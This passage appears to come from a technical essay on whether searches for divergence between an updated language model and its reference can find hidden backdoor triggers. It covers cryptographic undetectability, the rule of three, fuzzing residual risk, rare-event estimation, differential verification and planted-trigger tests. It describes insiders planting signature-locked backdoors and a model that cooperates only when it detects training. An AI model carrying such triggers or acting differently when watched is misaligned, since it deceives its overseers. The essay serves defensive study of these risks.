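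The models still classified 82% to 87% of the hard rule's training examples correctly, because they had memorized individual lists without learning the rule. Like "copper lantern Tuesday", a memorized list is a single point that may have no slope around it to guide a search.

A rule can also be easy to learn from examples that are hard to find. Anyone with a few dozen prompts that contain a password, and a few dozen that don't, can work out the password. But the theorem doesn't cover how to find prompts that contain it, which is the problem the searcher has to solve. Kaneko acknowledges that getting representative examples remains a barrier, and PICCOLO's growing difficulty with nine and ten strings shows how this barrier can defeat a search.

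### Do the theorems apply to ordinary training?

All three results involve an attacker. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes the theoretical setting as an ordinary training process plus an adversary who modifies it. When a developer trains a model on untampered data, nobody holds a secret key or benefits from hiding anything.

This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces changes that are cryptographically impossible to find. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that anything like their obfuscated circuit would arise that way. Kaneko's hard rule also supports this doubt, because the models failed to learn it even from 10,000 triggers. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process. Christiano and colleagues think this may be enough to detect a trigger despite obfuscation, just as the original key would expose the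 trigger in their construction.

On the other side, trained networks are already hard to interpret, and Christiano and colleagues find it much more plausible that training obfuscates a behaviour in this informal sense. Their encouraging results may not carry over to ordinary training, because they require a randomly chosen trigger, whereas in ordinary training the trigger comes from the data and the network's design. The researchers are particularly concerned about a model that cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when those signs are missing. A defence that learns new functions from such a model's answers relies on the same kind of process that produced the problem, so it might reproduce it.

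The arguments against applying the cryptographic theorem to ordinary updates seem stronger than those for it, but the search can still miss a condition simply because it has ten parts or occurs late in a long agent session. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of good and bad examples was enough to create conditions that nobody had chosen, and some survived further training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

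The theorem is directly relevant if someone other than the developer had control of the weights. An employee with access to the checkpoint, or an outside company that did the fine-tuning, could in principle build a signature check into the model and keep the key. No improvement to the search would then find the trigger, so the developer would have to protect the training process or look for signs of tampering in the weights.

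## What does a search that finds nothing prove?

Even when a model contains no cryptographic lock, a search that finds nothing may have missed a change. How reassuring the result is depends on how the search chose its prompts. Random sampling supports a precise statement about ordinary use. If the search used an optimizer, a developer has to measure separately how well the optimizer finds known changes.

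### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of ordinary prompts have a divergence above some threshold, say 5 nats. One random prompt misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

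p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if 10,000 random prompts show no large divergence, the rate of such prompts is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million prompts. If only the first token of each answer is compared, that means six million forward passes, about as many as 12 GCG runs with two models, which a large developer could easily run. For a service that answers a hundred million prompts a day, lowering the upper bound to one such prompt a day would take 300 million test prompts.

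The rule covers only the distribution the developer sampled from. A sample of English conversations supports no conclusion about how the model behaves as a coding agent, or how it responds to an attacker who knows the trigger.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest sampling instead from a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, however small. But this can take an enormous number of samples. If a program picks 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the invented three-token trigger "copper lantern Tuesday" can start at 18 positions, so it appears with probability 18 / 50,000³, or about 1.4 × 10^-13. Ruling it out by random sampling would take about 20 trillion prompts.

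### Why the rule fails for an adaptive search

A 500-step GCG run that finds nothing does not show that fewer than one prompt in 85,000 diverges strongly, even though it tests 256,000 candidates. The 512 candidates at each step differ from a single prompt by only one token, so if there is no trigger near that prompt, all 512 will miss. The candidates also don't come from ordinary use, so there is no population of prompts to which the rate could apply. Nor does the number of prompts tried show how an adaptive search compares with random sampling, since it can be far better or no better at all depending on how much a trigger leaks.

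The rule does work for restarts. Suppose 100 runs start from independent random prompts, use the same settings and share no information. If none of them finds a large divergence, another such run has less than a 3% chance of finding one, with 95% confidence. This is only weak evidence that the model has no large divergence, because 100 runs would almost certainly all miss a trigger that only one run in a million reaches.

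### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers have studied this problem in more depth. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input triggers a bug nobody has found yet. Testers can't measure it directly because they don't know which inputs trigger the remaining bugs.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treated testing like a survey of animal species. Each piece of code that an input can execute counts as a species, and so does each bug. The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes, uses the singletons, the species that have appeared exactly once:

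expected number of new species in the next input ≈ number of singletons / number of inputs so far.

If many species have appeared only once, there are probably more to find. Since a new bug is one kind of new species, the estimated chance of finding a new species is also an upper limit on the residual risk, even when the tests have found no bugs.

This limit can be very loose. In an example from Lee and Böhme, a program's 100th run takes an unusually long path, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.2, which is too large to be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. In tests on eight real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. It still overestimated the chance of finding a bug, with average errors of 39 to 348 times the true risk in four programs.

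Those tests used blackbox fuzzing, in which every input is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Greybox fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further, much as GCG continues from its best candidate. This makes particular bugs easier to find as the campaign goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this effect adaptive bias and finds that it makes blackbox estimators substantially understate the risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk.

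Estimators designed for greybox fuzzing are not very accurate either. Lee and Böhme tested three and averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale. One gave values about 2,600 times too low, another gave values about 70 times too high, and their improved version of the second gave values about 33 times too high.

A developer could avoid adaptive bias by treating each independent restart of a divergence search as one sample. Because neuron coverage is a poor guide to what a search has explored, reviewers could instead group disagreements by cause, such as a new heading style or an updated tax rate, and treat each cause as a species. If 12 causes each appear only once in 1,000 restarts, the next restart has roughly a 1.2% chance of revealing a new cause. The grouping takes judgement, and the estimate includes only causes that this search can reach.

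### The cost of further discoveries

Extending a search that has found nothing adds less reassurance than one might expect. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analyzed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines.

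A simple model of blackbox fuzzing explains this. If each input finds bug i with probability p_i, then n inputs find on average

S(n) = Σ [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^n ], summed over every bug i.

The same formula applies to independent restarts. Suppose a model has five triggers, which a single restart reaches with probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Ten restarts find 0.8 of them on average, 100 find 1.7 and 1,000 find 2.7, so each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly one trigger. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the recorded times and assumed that the machines coordinate without overhead, so their figures are also optimistic.

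### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Another approach is to estimate how often a rare event occurs without waiting for it to happen by chance. Wu and Hilton compared several ways of doing this for single language models. One is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution q that favours the event and corrects for the difference from the ordinary distribution p:

probability of the event = average over prompts x from q of [ p(x) / q(x) ] · e(x),

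where e(x) is 1 if the event occurs on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose one particular prompt causes the event, and it has a probability of one in a million under p and one half under q. In 1,000 draws from q, it appears about 500 times, each time with a weight of 0.000002. The average is one in a million, as it should be.

The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompts were artificial, such as strings of random Spanish tokens, and the event was the model ranking a chosen token as the most likely next one. Running each model on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution established that the event's true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was allowed only about 65,000 samples.

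*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* tests two forms of importance sampling. The first uses gradients to sample tokens more often if they make the event more likely, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through the prompts, replacing tokens much as GCG does, so it can pick up combinations of tokens. The paper also tests Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the event. It splits the final activations for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

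On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 1.92 for the other form of importance sampling, 2.16 for recombination and 2.62 for the best constant guess. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 11 times too high or about four times too low. This is respectable for such rare events, but Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

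*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because it had found no prompt that produced them. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that no such prompt exists, since the search may have missed it.

Recombination avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination did better when the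 scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety check probably should.

Later work deals with whole answers. For a fixed prompt, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas ordinary sampling would need 30,000 just to rule out such a rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Either method could help check a suspicious prompt for rare bad answers, but neither finds such prompts.

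### Extrapolating from the highest values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst prompt in a large sample from the worst prompts in a small one. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows a particular behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log( −log p ).

The method assumes that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ is a linear function of ψ. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to smaller fractions.

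Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, so its magnitude has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in n, the probability reaches 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million.

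In a test of the method, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

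These are good results, but the largest samples were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, and both came from the same distribution. The line also depends on only ten scores, so it can vary considerably between samples.

### Applying these estimates to two models

To use importance sampling on an update, a developer would define the event as a divergence above a threshold. The prompts would have to come from a distribution with computable probabilities, such as the reference model's own outputs. The random walk could then favour prompts with high divergence. The search would still be hard because it would have no early signal to follow, and it would still return an estimate of zero if it found nothing.

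Recombination is attractive because it doesn't have to find the trigger. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy if one treats the hashes as random. However, their method relies on a geometric shortcut that works for one model's most likely token but not for disagreement between two models. The activations halfway between two opposite disagreements may correspond to perfect agreement. Parulekar and Liu's stages need only a score, so they could use divergence instead of the original score, but the program would have to model both networks' activations together. A model of ordinary activations may also give badly wrong probabilities if a trigger activates a direction that ordinary prompts never use.

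Jones and colleagues' method would be the easiest to adapt. Total variation lies between 0 and 1, so it could replace the elicitation probability. The forecast might work for a change that grows stronger as prompts get closer to a topic, such as the misaligned answers about fishing. It would fail for a backdoor whose password has no partial effect, because the ten highest scores would look the same with or without the backdoor.

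No published study seems to have tried any of these adaptations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy" even for single models.

### Proving that two networks agree

Formal verification tries to prove that two networks agree on every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. For an original network f and a changed version f′, the aim is to show that

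| f′(x) − f(x) | < ε for every x in the region,

where ε is the largest difference that the developer will accept.

*ReluDiff* (2020) tracks the range of possible differences between two networks. Suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.1x, for x between 0 and 1. The first output lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 2.1. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −2 to 2.1. But subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, which lies between 0 and 0.1. *ReluDiff* similarly pairs each neuron with its counterpart and carries limits on their difference through the layers. If the final limit is too loose, the program splits the input region into smaller ones and tries again. In one pass, it could prove that two identical networks agree, a test that the other tools of the time failed.

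*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) made the limits tighter and the method many orders of magnitude faster. According to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), DiffRNN extended the idea to recurrent networks, which process sequences. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) reports that a newer tool, VeryDiff, proved equivalence in about 35 times as many cases as the general verifier Marabou on one set of handwritten-digit classifiers. VeryDiff can also check weaker properties, such as whether both networks choose the same class.

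Language models are far larger than these classifiers. Even a large digit classifier, with 784 input pixels and four layers of 1,024 neurons, would have about four million weights. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 1,750 times as large. Transformers also multiply activations together, which *ReluDiff* can't handle, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer. There seems to be no published proof of equivalence for a language model of practical size.

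A real update would also fail the test because developers want it to differ from its reference. They would need a narrower property, for example that the update refuses whenever the reference almost certainly refuses. A proof of such a property, if feasible, would rule out violations that no search could find, including those behind undetectable backdoors.

### Planting triggers to test the search

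In the meantime, a developer can measure how often its search finds planted triggers. Someone plants triggers of graded difficulty in copies of the updated model, and the search team runs its usual search on each copy without knowing what the triggers are. The developer then calculates the share of triggers found at each level of difficulty. Researchers have planted triggers to test other searches, but nobody seems to have measured a divergence search this way.

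The nearest precedent comes from software, where Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer on 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability. In all 20 runs, it found the same vulnerability within 20 seconds on one machine. It never found two others, even with the equivalent of about 1,000 machines. A single average would hide such differences, so it is better to report results separately for each level of difficulty.

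The results below are invented and assume 20 copies per level. The last column shows the chance that the real update contains a trigger of that kind after a search finds nothing, if the chance was 1% before the search. If the initial chance is p and the search recovers a share r of such triggers, the remaining chance is p(1 − r) / (1 − pr), ignoring false alarms.

| Planted trigger | Recovered | 95% confidence interval | Remaining chance |
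|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 19 of 20 | 75% to 100% | 0.05% |
| Three tokens, with partial effects | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% | 0.30% |
| Three tokens, after training on near misses | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% | 0.85% |
| Ten tokens, after training on near misses | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% | 1.0% |

In this example, a failed search is strong evidence against a one-token trigger but almost no evidence against the hardest triggers. The intervals are wide because there are only 20 copies, each of which requires its own training and search. Repeating the analysis with the first 10 restarts, then the first 100, then all of them would show whether more computation is likely to help.

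The planted triggers have to be realistic. The developer should dilute the training data so that payloads don't leak, and should also search some copies of the model that had the same extra training without a trigger. It also needs to decide beforehand what counts as recovering a trigger, such as finding a prompt from which a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can work it out. The developer should hold back some triggers until it has finished adjusting the search. Otherwise, the search may become good only at finding the triggers used to adjust it.

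A careful test covers only the kinds of trigger that somebody thought to plant. Recovering every planted password wouldn't show that the search can find a change that depends on both topic and tone, or one that ordinary training created by accident. The developer could include some accidental changes in the test, for instance by repeating the fish-recipe experiment, but can't know how closely they resemble those in the real update. If all the planted triggers fit into a short user message, a perfect score doesn't show what the model does after several hours of work as an agent.
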